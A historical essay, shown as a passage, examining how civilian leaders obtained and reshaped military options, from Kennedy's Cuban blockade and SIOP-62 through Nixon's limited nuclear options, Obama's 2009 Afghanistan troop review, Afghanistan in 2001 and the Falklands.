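Kennedy took a familiar naval operation and changed its list of banned cargo, timing, first target and diplomatic meaning in under a week. He could do this because few of the changes required the crews to learn anything new. Searching a Lebanese freighter, for example, takes the same boats and drill as searching a Soviet one. Allison allowed for this when he wrote that leaders can decide which organizations carry out which programs, and the blockade suggests that such decisions can matter a great deal.

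### Did the Navy ignore an order to move the line?

In Allison's account, the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested on Tuesday 23 October drawing the blockade line closer to Cuba, so that Khrushchev would have longer to think before the first interception. Kennedy's aides later wrote that the president agreed at once and overrode the Navy's protests.

Allison doubted that the blockade line had moved. The Navy boarded the *Marucla* at 7:50 in the morning, 180 miles north-east of Nassau, after the destroyer *John R. Pierce* had trailed it since about 10:30 the night before. Working back from the boarding, he estimated that the destroyer had begun trailing the ship on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He also found that a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, had reached Havana, although the first tanker the Navy officially hailed was the *Bucharest*. He concluded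 that the Navy had probably resisted the president's order, forcing Kennedy to let one or more ships through.

Poole, too, places the line 500 miles from Cuba, so Allison was probably right about where the ships were. The inference that the Navy defied Kennedy is much weaker. Bouchard (1988) found in *Use of Naval Force in Crises* that the White House had complete and timely information on every Navy unit in the quarantine, and that McNamara went to a naval briefing every evening at ten. The Navy could hardly have kept 20 warships in the wrong place for days without Kennedy or McNamara noticing. A simpler explanation for the tankers is that oil was not on the forbidden list and ExComm itself was deciding which ships to let pass.

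The position of the line mattered less than officials in Washington thought, because Moscow had ordered most of the ships bound for Cuba to turn back before the blockade took effect, including two that were carrying intermediate-range missiles. By late Tuesday, US naval intelligence and the National Security Agency had signs of this, but they feared a trick and waited to be sure. ExComm therefore met on Wednesday morning believing that Soviet ships were still approaching the line. When McCone reported that six had stopped or turned, Rusk whispered that the other fellow had just blinked. The intelligence officers' caution was an ordinary professional habit, but it left the president preparing for a confrontation that Khrushchev had already decided to avoid.

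### The quarrel in Flag Plot

McNamara's argument with Anderson in Flag Plot, the Navy's command centre in the Pentagon, is probably the best-known story about routine in the crisis. In Allison's version, which he took from the journalist Elie Abel, it happened on Wednesday, after the Soviet ships had stopped. McNamara asked who would make the first interception, whether there were Russian speakers aboard, and how the Navy would deal with submarines. Anderson waved the Navy's regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. McNamara said he didn't give a damn what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson then invited him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

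Poole puts the quarrel at about ten on Tuesday night and gives two sharply different accounts of it. Anderson remembered McNamara asking why one destroyer was out of line. It was following a Soviet submarine, which the Navy knew about from intelligence so secret that two of McNamara's companions were not cleared to hear it. Anderson took him aside to explain, and afterwards suggested, in what he thought was a joking tone, that McNamara go home and leave the matter to the Navy. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, remembered Anderson snapping that it was none of McNamara's business and that the Navy had been doing this since John Paul Jones. On the way out, McNamara told Gilpatric that he had lost confidence in Anderson. The following May, the White House announced that Anderson would be replaced.

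Nobody recorded the exchange, so the exact words can't be recovered, but the date matters more. If Poole is right, the quarrel came before ExComm learned that the ships had turned, and it cannot have grown out of the tension Allison describes on Wednesday. Both of Poole's witnesses agree that McNamara asked detailed questions and that Anderson resented them, but neither says the Navy disobeyed an order.

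Anderson had a point about detailed control from Washington. Bouchard, a naval officer who interviewed or wrote to dozens of those involved, argues that Kennedy and McNamara were trying to run operations centrally through a command system designed for delegation. They had not first worked out with the military which decisions they would keep for themselves. The demand for constant reports helped overload the radio circuits, and the highest-priority messages took up to 48 hours to arrive. When Captain Donald Lassell, who commanded the patrol between Florida and Cuba, sent an urgent order recalling his ships, it took 38 hours to reach his flagship, no more than 150 miles away, and he had to get word to it by helicopter. The aircraft carrier *Essex* never received an order to join the blockade force and arrived in time only because its admiral had already moved in the right direction on his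 own authority.

McNamara's questions were still the right ones, because a captain following the manual could have started a fight that the president was trying to avoid, and Anderson was in no position to judge what risk was politically acceptable. Bouchard's evidence suggests that McNamara should have asked these questions months earlier, when the Navy could have adapted its procedures to the answers.

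### Submarine B-59

Allison's 1969 article mentions submarines mainly as one of the things McNamara asked Anderson about. Later evidence suggests that they were perhaps the most dangerous part of the blockade.

On 23 October Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks to force Soviet submarines to the surface. After talking to McNamara he modified the order to permit a "noise type", according to office journals that the National Security Archive describes. The Navy then worked out a signal in which a ship would drop four or five small practice charges, meant to be harmless, to tell a submarine to surface. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but Soviet submarine officers later said that it never reached them.

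On 27 October American destroyers found the submarine B-59 near the quarantine line and began dropping practice charges and hand grenades. The submarine was extremely hot inside and short of air and battery power, and the crew had had no recent contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard too and helped calm Savitsky.

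Other veterans have questioned parts of Orlov's story. In Arkhipov's account, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired tracer rounds, and Savitsky ordered an urgent dive. The witnesses agree that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and that the crew was exhausted, but they disagree about how close anyone came to firing the torpedo.

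An old routine was only partly to blame for the danger. The president had noticed the usual procedure, objected to it and obtained a gentler one within a day. But the new signal, an exploding practice charge, was safe only if both sides knew what it meant, and civilian leaders in Washington could not ensure that the Soviet crew did. To a crew that had not received the code, the charge would sound much like an attack.

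### The nuclear alert

On 22 October US forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3, a higher state of readiness. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, began moving to DEFCON 2, the last stage before war. Kennedy intended the alert to deter the Soviet Union and protect the bombers. He approved it as a single measure, but it set off a great many local procedures.

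In 1969, Allison hypothesized that an enemy's procedures for going on alert could raise the risk of accidental firing more than the balance of weapons did. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested a similar idea on American forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified military histories.

Sagan found that crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had fitted nuclear warheads to missiles they normally used for tests. But one missile stayed on the test schedule, and the base launched it across the Pacific in the early hours of 26 October, at the height of the alert. Apparently nobody in Washington had considered how a launch from a base full of armed missiles might look to Soviet observers. The launch illustrates Allison's prediction that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today.

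The alert also created new hazards. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

On the morning of 28 October, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. Commanders had hurriedly turned the radar to face Cuba. A satellite came over the horizon while a test tape was running, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack. Air defence headquarters learned that the report was wrong when nothing exploded. In Montana, meanwhile, officers were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service before all the safeguards against an unauthorized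 launch were working.

Sagan drew on two schools of thought about dangerous technologies. One holds that good training and backup systems can make an organization very safe. The other holds that complicated systems with little slack will sometimes fail however careful people are, and that backups can add failures of their own. He concluded that the second explained more of what he found. His critics can correctly answer that officers caught every mistake in time, but at Moorestown they did so by waiting to see whether Tampa was hit. The incidents show that there were hazards Kennedy had no means of knowing about, though not how probable an accidental war was.

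#### The U-2 over Chukotka

On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect air samples, which the Air Force checked for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to escort him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Sagan found that little besides the American pilots' discipline prevented them from firing. Maultsby ran low on fuel, glided part of the way, and landed safely in Alaska.

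According to Poole, McNamara and the Chiefs heard at 1:40 p.m. on October 27 that a U-2 had flown over Chukotka, in the Soviet Far East. About 20 minutes later they learned that another U-2 was overdue over Cuba, where a Soviet missile had shot it down. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the aircraft over Chukotka could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

ExComm had been closely watching reconnaissance over Cuba, but the Arctic flights were unrelated to Cuba and stayed on the schedule because no one with a view of the whole crisis had thought to cancel them. Bouchard lists seven kinds of operation that the White House watched closely, including the quarantine, flights over Cuba and preparations for invasion. He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had ever deliberately chosen which activities to watch.

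### Soviet routines in Cuba

The Soviet military shipped the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but built sites that were easy to recognize from the air, which puzzled the Americans. In his 1971 book, Allison attributed this to different organizations following their own habits. The organizations that transported the missiles were good at concealment. The builders laid out the sites in the same pattern they used at home, where they had never needed to hide such sites, and put up little camouflage until the Americans had found them. Allison also noted that Soviet troops, who had arrived in civilian clothes, formed up in ranks on the docks and decorated their barracks with military emblems.

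The standard layout did help the Americans. Photo interpreters had seen similar sites in the Soviet Union, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had supplied manuals for the missiles. Allison's explanation has held up well on this point.

Russian files show that Soviet planners did consider camouflage but misjudged it badly. According to Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok's *Blundering on the Brink* (2023), a Soviet delegation visited Cuba before the deployment and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. When the commander of the missile division inspected the ground that summer, he found the palms much too sparse. By then Khrushchev had committed himself, and the troops faced a tight schedule and difficult ground. Secrecy probably made the mistake worse, since few people who knew Cuba were in a position to object.

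The same example therefore supports one part of Allison's theory more strongly than another. The layout of the sites followed routine, but the poor camouflage came largely from a bad estimate that leaders accepted because it suited them.

### What Kennedy changed and what he could not see

Kennedy got his way most often when he asked the military to do less than a plan called for. He limited the blockade to weapons and had depth charges replaced with signals. On 21 October he asked for assurance that US crews would not fire the Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy without his permission, even under Soviet attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered his worry unrealistic and opposed any further steps. The next day, the US commander in Europe was nevertheless told to destroy or disable the missiles if there was a danger of unauthorized launch.

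Kennedy also set aside a plan his own advisers had made. On 23 October ExComm had agreed that if the Cubans or Soviets shot down a U-2, US aircraft should promptly attack the site responsible. When a U-2 was shot down on the 27th, Kennedy did not order the attack. The recordings show that he spent much of that day discussing a trade of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the missiles in Cuba, an option that no military plan contained. That evening Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed.

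American leaders did not know several other facts about the Soviet forces in Cuba. The freighter *Aleksandrovsk*, carrying nuclear warheads, reached a Cuban port early on 24 October, a few hours before the quarantine began. US intelligence had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, so Taylor was confident that the forces at hand could beat the Cubans without a call-up of reserves. Planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion even if nobody used nuclear weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). Taylor called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible", also on the condition that nobody used nuclear weapons. The Soviets had nuclear warheads in Cuba for their short-range Luna rockets, but American policymakers did not find out until 1992.

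An invasion could therefore have gone according to OPLAN 316 and still ended in nuclear war. Better staff work would not have removed this risk, because the planners were missing a fact about the other side.

### Why thirteen days mattered

In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. Allison quoted the remark as if it were about discovering the missiles a week later. The recordings support what Kennedy actually said. He was ready to bomb on the first day, when the choice seemed to be between a small air strike and a large one. The blockade became the leading option only on the third day, and the Navy needed almost six more days to put it into effect.

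Some options also became riskier with time. Kennedy pointed out on 20 October that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. Two days later the intelligence staff rated four medium-range sites as operational and expected two more within five days. An air strike on the 27th would have been better organized than one on the 21st, but the Soviets could have fired more missiles in response.

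Kennedy could wait partly because the main plan let him prepare an attack without starting it. HistoryNet's editors, introducing an account by the aerial photograph analyst Dino Brugioni, call the build-up the largest short-term mobilization between the Second World War and the Gulf War of 1991. They add that it did not become another 1914 because the trains and planes could still stop. The German army in 1914 could not mobilize without moving on Liège, but the American aircraft in Florida could stay on their runways at twelve hours' notice while diplomats exchanged letters.

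On 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended launching the full air strike no later than Monday the 29th, unless there was irrefutable evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. An invasion would follow seven days after the strike. On Sunday morning, the 28th, Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles.

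## How have civilian leaders got options their militaries had not prepared?

In October 1962 President Kennedy adapted a naval blockade to his purposes in under a week. A year earlier, during a crisis over West Berlin, he had asked how far he could adapt the plan for nuclear war. That plan was finished, and the military had forces on alert to carry it out, but it offered little except an enormous attack on several countries at once. Presidents did not get a much smaller option until the mid-1970s.

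### What SIOP-62 would have done

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined the nuclear plans of the Air Force, Navy and Army. Before 1960 each regional commander planned his own attacks, and several often wanted to hit the same target. A joint staff in Omaha, under General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, then wrote one plan for all of them. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

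Power's staff began with more than 80,000 potential targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Many were close enough together for one weapon to destroy several, so the plan needed only 1,060 aiming points. These figures come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for Kennedy. The plan's 14 options differed only in how long the forces had to get ready. With almost no warning, they could launch 1,004 aircraft and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons, compared with 2,244 carrying 3,267 if they had more than 14 hours.

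In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, or 108 million people, and 104 million Chinese, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The Soviet figures don't quite agree, since the Joint Chiefs counted 217 million people, and 54 percent of that would be 117 million. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files on the plan in 1981, found an estimate of 285 million Soviet and Chinese dead.

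Even so, the attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The Chiefs expected an American first strike to severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States.

Much of the killing followed from the planners' rule that they needed a 95 percent assurance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. On average, a SIOP weapon had a 56.8 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding. If weapons succeed or fail independently, two give an 81 percent chance that at least one succeeds, three give 92 percent and four give almost 97 percent. Raising the requirement from 75 to 95 percent therefore means using four weapons instead of two, and on many targets more than one would explode.

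The planners also ignored fire when they estimated damage. *The Creation of SIOP-62*, a National Security Archive document collection, reports that by their criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki took three 80-kiloton weapons, although the United States had devastated Nagasaki itself with one 22-kiloton weapon (Burr 2004). It also reports that the commandant of the Marine Corps objected to a plan that attacked communist countries whether or not they were in the war.

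President Eisenhower helped to create the constraint that Kennedy inherited in SIOP-62. In February 1960 he approved the plan's main features, a mixture of military and urban targets and a minimum assurance of 75 percent, though he later said that his first report on the plan frightened the devil out of him.

### What the Chiefs told Kennedy in September 1961

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy on 13 September 1961 that a president could spare most targets in Eastern Europe, and could even rule out direct attacks on cities. But the staff had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", and had no way to rework it quickly once the order went out. Later bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the air defences in their path. Weapons the president held back might not survive to be used later.

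Lemnitzer also argued that sparing cities would achieve little. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, many of them near cities, and fallout would still kill many millions. The Soviets probably could not tell such an attack from a total one. Lemnitzer fairly described SIOP-62 with the cities removed, but he did not show that a plan with far fewer military targets would have the same result.

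Six days later General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, sent Lemnitzer the president's questions in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. Kennedy asked whether he could leave whole areas out of the attack and at what risk, whether he could stop it if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm. In a covering note, Taylor advised Kennedy to separate what the forces could do now from what they might do later. If officers said that flexibility would reduce effectiveness, Taylor added, Kennedy should find out whether the loss was serious enough to rule the option out.

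Power does not seem to have answered these questions when he met Kennedy the next day. The brief record in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* is mostly about intelligence. Power wanted to resume spy flights over the Soviet Union, and said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first.

### Kaysen's smaller attack

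By then Kennedy had a summary of an alternative. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, had written it with help from a few others, including Henry Rowen, a former RAND analyst who worked at the Pentagon. Kaysen had been working for the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for about a month.

Under the military's plans, NATO would send in increasingly large ground forces if the Soviets blocked access to West Berlin. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked whether the president would really respond to the defeat of three divisions by killing more than half the Soviet population. He proposed preparing a first strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States, while holding most American weapons in reserve to deter an attack on American cities.

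He counted 88 aiming points: 46 for bomber bases, 26 for the staging bases that bombers would use on their way to the United States, and 16 for long-range missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points to hit first. He assumed that 21 bombers could each hit two neighbouring points, covering 42, and that 20 more could each hit one of the rest, so he needed 41 bombers. To allow for losing a quarter of them on the way, he divided 41 by 0.75 and got 55.

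The bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many places and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill 500,000 to a million people.

Kaysen's raid depended on the bombers arriving undetected, and he admitted that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether crews could do it. If a few Soviet weapons survived and hit New York and Chicago, five to 13 million Americans could die. He also seems to have allowed only 25 aiming points for the missiles facing Western Europe. Two weeks later, US intelligence had identified about 50 such sites in the western Soviet Union and estimated a total of 75. Still, he was comparing the raid with SIOP-62, under which he expected at least 16 million American casualties.

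Kaysen also found that if the president recalled bombers from the line where they had to wait for a final order, they would be out of action for most of a day, a problem that a better target list would not solve. They took about six hours to reach the line, and then needed another six to fly home and eight to get ready again. Kaysen feared that this would make officials reluctant to believe that an alarm was false.

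He enclosed with his memo a draft presidential order for alternative plans, with a progress report due by 25 September. Lemnitzer replied to the study on 11 October. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Lemnitzer called SIOP-62 far better than anything before it and said that real flexibility would have to wait for forces that could survive an attack. Burr reads this reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no alternative to the full plan. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement, so Kennedy never had to find out whether the small raid could work.

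Some of Kaysen's colleagues disliked the idea for a different reason. They worried that a president might actually use a plan that could kill "only" a million people. Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and close adviser, shouting at Kaysen that he was crazy.

### Why limited nuclear options took so long

McNamara got changes in the next plan, SIOP-63, which separated military targets from cities and offered five main options. But an insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". The Joint Staff reviewed the plan's guidance in 1964. Policymakers still accepted the huge attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018).

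President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first SIOP briefing a week after the inauguration in January 1969. They thought the options were not credible as threats and not usable in a crisis. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) gives the numbers for 1971.

| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | nuclear forces outside cities, command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
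| Strike first | those, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first | those, plus nuclear forces in cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate | nuclear and other military targets outside cities, command centres | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliate | those, plus nuclear forces in cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Kissinger began by asking for studies. In January 1969, he asked the agencies to review the whole US military posture in a National Security Study Memorandum, NSSM-3. When officials discussed the draft study in May, he raised the possibility of a small Soviet nuclear attack, which a senior CIA official called the least likely case. In July, he asked in NSSM-64 how well US forces could deter and respond to such attacks, without mentioning the SIOP. The Pentagon answered that US forces could carry out a prepared attack well, but that the command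 centres probably could not survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war.

A new plan could not remove that obstacle. The plan also had technical difficulties. Each bomber's route and timing depended on what earlier weapons had destroyed, so removing one target could mean rechecking many flights. Crews needed most of a day to load a new target into a Minuteman missile, until the Air Force installed a computer link in the 1970s that cut the time to about half an hour. James Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that limited strikes also required more accurate missiles.

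Only the targeting staff in Omaha could turn an idea into an attack that crews could fly, and it guarded its work closely. When Kissinger visited in March 1970, the commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported that briefers had deliberately avoided certain aspects of the SIOP. Even the president had limited access, and according to a 1962 note quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he could not implement the plan without consulting the Defense Department.

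Secrecy also separated people working on the same problem. In early 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, lead a panel on the war plans. Kissinger's staff told him about the panel's report in July, when the Joint Chiefs were already reviewing it. Meanwhile, Strategic Air Command was doing its own study of smaller attacks. Its commander, General John Meyer, said in 1973 that designing real ones would require a presidential order.

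Only Nixon could give such an order, and he did not do so for five years. When Kissinger brought up reforming what he called the "horror strategy" in July 1970, Nixon showed little enthusiasm. Nixon gave the issue little time, which fits Krasner's point about presidential attention.

Officials also disagreed about whether limited options would make nuclear war more likely. Kissinger worried that a president whose only options were huge nuclear attacks would be paralysed in a crisis. In 1969 General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force argued that after a few nuclear explosions, both sides would still have stronger reasons to hold back than to launch everything. Meyer doubted that the Soviets would see an attack with more than a few missiles as limited. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, thought they might escalate through a misunderstanding. In December 1973 State Department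 planners warned that the new options could weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but he disagreed with much of it.

Nobody could settle this argument, because it depended on how Soviet leaders would behave after the first nuclear explosions. The argument was also a legitimate reason for delay. An officer who resisted limited options might have been protecting a routine, but might also have thought a president would be safer without them.

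In February 1973 Kissinger ordered an interagency review, which Foster also led. It took four months and favoured a wider range of attacks. In August Kissinger told the Joint Chiefs to start planning as though Nixon had already signed the decision, and the director of the Joint Staff said the work could take two years. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which called for a wide range of limited options. Detailed guidance followed in April, and SIOP-5 took effect in early 1976, seven years after the first briefing.

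The new options did not satisfy Kissinger either. The planners had been slow to produce smaller attacks, but he also did not know how small he wanted them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* reports that in 1974 he found many of the options too timid and feared that a mild strike would encourage the enemy to continue. According to Kaplan, Kissinger asked for a plan for a limited response to a Soviet invasion of Iran. Officers first proposed nearly 200 weapons, which appalled him, and then an atomic mine and two weapons on the roads into the country, which he thought too weak. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* reports that he later claimed to have lost faith in limited options altogether.

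### The Afghanistan review of 2009

In the autumn of 2009 President Obama argued with his commanders about how many more troops to send to Afghanistan, where the United States already had about 68,000. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces there, had offered him three main choices: about 10,000 more troops to train Afghan forces, 40,000 for a broad campaign against the Taliban, or 85,000 for a larger one. McChrystal recommended 40,000.

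Bob Woodward, in *Obama's Wars* (2010), describes a meeting on 11 November 2009 at which Obama saw four options for sending more troops to Afghanistan: 85,000, 40,000, 30,000 to 35,000, and 20,000. Obama complained that two were unrealistic and that the other two were nearly the same. The option of 30,000 to 35,000 was General McChrystal's 40,000 with the decision on the last brigade postponed for a year. Obama said the military had, in effect, given him one option.

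The list looked like the trick Allison described, in which officials put their favourite option between two extremes. But McChrystal may have sincerely believed that 40,000 was the smallest force that could do the job, and the White House was partly responsible for the size of that job. In March 2009 Obama had set the goal of disrupting, dismantling and defeating al-Qaeda. That summer, a plan from his National Security Council staff told the military to defeat the insurgency. In October, McChrystal showed officials a slide that gave his mission as defeating the Taliban. Some of them thought this far too ambitious, but he could cite the National Security Council staff's plan to support it.

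Janine Davidson (2013), a former Pentagon planning official, explains why presidents and officers quarrel over options in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*. Officers learn to start with a clear objective and work out the forces it requires. Presidents often want to see what different forces could achieve, and at what cost, before they commit to an objective. Each side then waits for the other and thinks the other is failing to do its job.

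The 20,000-troop option came from inside the military, but not through the chain of command. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked on it at the request of Vice President Joe Biden, who wanted a narrower campaign against terrorists. According to Woodward, Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman, tried to keep it from the White House until Obama insisted on seeing it. Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, sent cables warning that the Afghan president was not an adequate partner for McChrystal's campaign.

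Obama finally dictated his own terms, which ran to about six pages. He approved 30,000 troops, close to a number that Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had suggested. They were to reverse the Taliban's momentum and keep it from overthrowing the government, without trying to defeat it completely or rebuild the country. Obama wanted the troops to arrive much sooner than the military had planned and to begin leaving in July 2011. On 29 November he read the terms to Gates, Mullen and General David Petraeus, who headed Central Command, and asked each man whether he could support them.

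Gates could also send about 3,000 more troops if he needed them, and allies promised roughly 7,000, so McChrystal got close to the force he had asked for. Obama changed the objective, the pace and the end date much more than the size of the force. Units still did familiar work, as they had in the blockade.

### What widened the choice, and what it cost

Outside analysts produced new ideas fastest, provided they could see the plans. Kaysen needed about a month, and he could criticize SIOP-62 in detail because he had the Joint Chiefs' own figures. But nobody who would have had to fly the raid had checked his proposal, and the Chiefs could set it aside without testing it. Foster's panel was slower but worked inside the Pentagon, where its findings could become guidance for the targeting staff. Both approaches exposed some of the country's most dangerous secrets to more people.

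Civilian leaders can produce written guidance quickly. On 16 October 1961, McNamara sent the Chiefs a new draft for SIOP-63, written mainly by Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst on his staff, and the Chiefs issued the final version 11 days later. The resulting plan still called for an enormous attack. Leaders who want a smaller one probably need to name the targets to spare and also limit the attack's size in writing, for instance by setting a maximum number of weapons or deaths. The drawback is that they must decide what they want before they know what the crisis will look like. A careless word can also have large consequences, as "defeat" did in 2009.

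One review is rarely enough, because leaders tend to learn from the military's first answer what they failed to specify. Obama held about ten meetings on Afghanistan in three months and got a different plan from the one he was first offered. Few issues can get that much of a president's time. Nixon left most of the meetings on nuclear options to Kissinger.

When leaders can get options from a rival source, it is harder for one organization to claim that nothing else is possible. Obama rejected Cartwright's option, but it still let him ask his commanders why they needed twice as many troops. The competing option also damaged trust. Officers suspected the White House of looking for someone who would give the advice it wanted, and someone leaked McChrystal's assessment and Eikenberry's cables to the press. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Gates wrote that it was unnecessary and insulting for Obama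 to make his decision a direct order.

All of these methods took time. While Obama deliberated, US forces in Afghanistan had their deadliest month of the war up to that point, and his critics accused him of dithering. The nuclear reforms took years, so in a crisis in 1970 Nixon would have had the same huge options he had rejected as unusable in 1969.

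## What happens when a crisis comes and no plan exists?

Kennedy had a plan, SIOP-62, that he could challenge, but leaders sometimes face a crisis for which their staffs have written no plan that fits. Such cases can be compared by asking what was missing, who supplied the first options, how long that took, and which existing capability those options used.

### Afghanistan, September 2001

On the night of the 11 September 2001 attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told President George W. Bush and his advisers that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble. The military had no ready-made plan for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, according to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. General Tommy Franks, who headed Central Command, had a set of strike options called Infinite Resolve, which officers had been refining since 1998. The Pentagon had begun to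 add a longer "phased campaign" in November 2000. Franks did not think any of this amounted to a plan for the job, and the early briefings disappointed Bush.

The United States had the aircraft, missiles and special forces it needed, but it had no bases close to landlocked Afghanistan and few people who knew the country. To address part of this problem, diplomats gave Pakistan seven demands on 13 September 2001, including landing and overflight rights. President Pervez Musharraf accepted all of them within about a day.

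Bush met his war council at Camp David on 15 and 16 September. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented a preliminary plan that drew on the phased campaign. Bob Woodward, in *Bush at War* (2002), describes three versions of it: cruise missiles alone, cruise missiles with bombers, and both with ground troops. Each version added to the one before, roughly as Allison would expect of officers who start from an existing strike plan. The troops were the new part, and Bush reportedly paid most attention to them.

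George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, instead proposed sending CIA teams into Afghanistan to work alongside the military's special operations units and with warlords who would join the fight against al-Qaeda. His officers had dealt with some of these commanders for years. Bush later called the proposal a turning point in his thinking. The first CIA team landed in Afghanistan on 26 September, about three weeks before the first Army Special Forces team.

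The air strikes began on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks. That was less than half of Rumsfeld's 60 days, but the United States did not have most of the bases it wanted until the end of October, so his estimate was reasonable for a larger operation. Tenet's teams, American aircraft and Afghan militias together made progress far faster than most people expected, and the Taliban fled Kabul in mid-November. They were less successful at catching al-Qaeda's leaders. Osama bin Laden escaped when Afghan forces attacked the caves at Tora Bora in December with only limited American support. Whether more American troops would have caught him is still disputed.

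Central Command was better prepared for a war in Iraq than for one in Afghanistan. Franks told the 9/11 Commission that his staff had begun revisiting plans for a full invasion of Iraq that summer. A Pentagon paper for Camp David listed Iraq as one of three priority targets, and Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, argued for striking it in the first round. Bush chose Afghanistan anyway and turned down Franks's request for more planning on Iraq. The United States invaded Iraq 18 months later, but in September 2001 the existence of an older plan did not decide which country it attacked.

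### The Falklands, April 1982

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory about 8,000 miles from Britain, on 2 April 1982. Two British aircraft carriers left Portsmouth on 5 April, before anyone had decided how they would retake the islands or whether they would have to (Lawrence Freedman, *The Official History of the Falklands Campaign*, 2005).

The *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), by a committee under Lord Franks, examined the British government's conduct before Argentina invaded the islands. It described a 1981 defence ministry paper on the forces Britain would need to deter or repel an attack. The ministry warned that a large naval force might arrive to find the islands already occupied, with no certainty of retaking them. In early March 1982 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote on a telegram from Buenos Aires that "we must make contingency plans," but four weeks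 later Britain still had no plan for recapturing the islands.

On the evening of 31 March, with an invasion apparently two days away, John Nott, the defence secretary, told Thatcher that his ministry believed Britain could not retake the islands once Argentina had them. Admiral Sir Henry Leach, the head of the Royal Navy, then joined the meeting. Thatcher recalled in her memoirs that he offered her a task force led by the two carriers, ready to leave in 48 hours, and told her that it could recover the islands. Leach seems to have believed this, but he also had a reason to want the navy to prove its worth, because he had spent much of the previous year fighting Nott's plans to cut the surface fleet.

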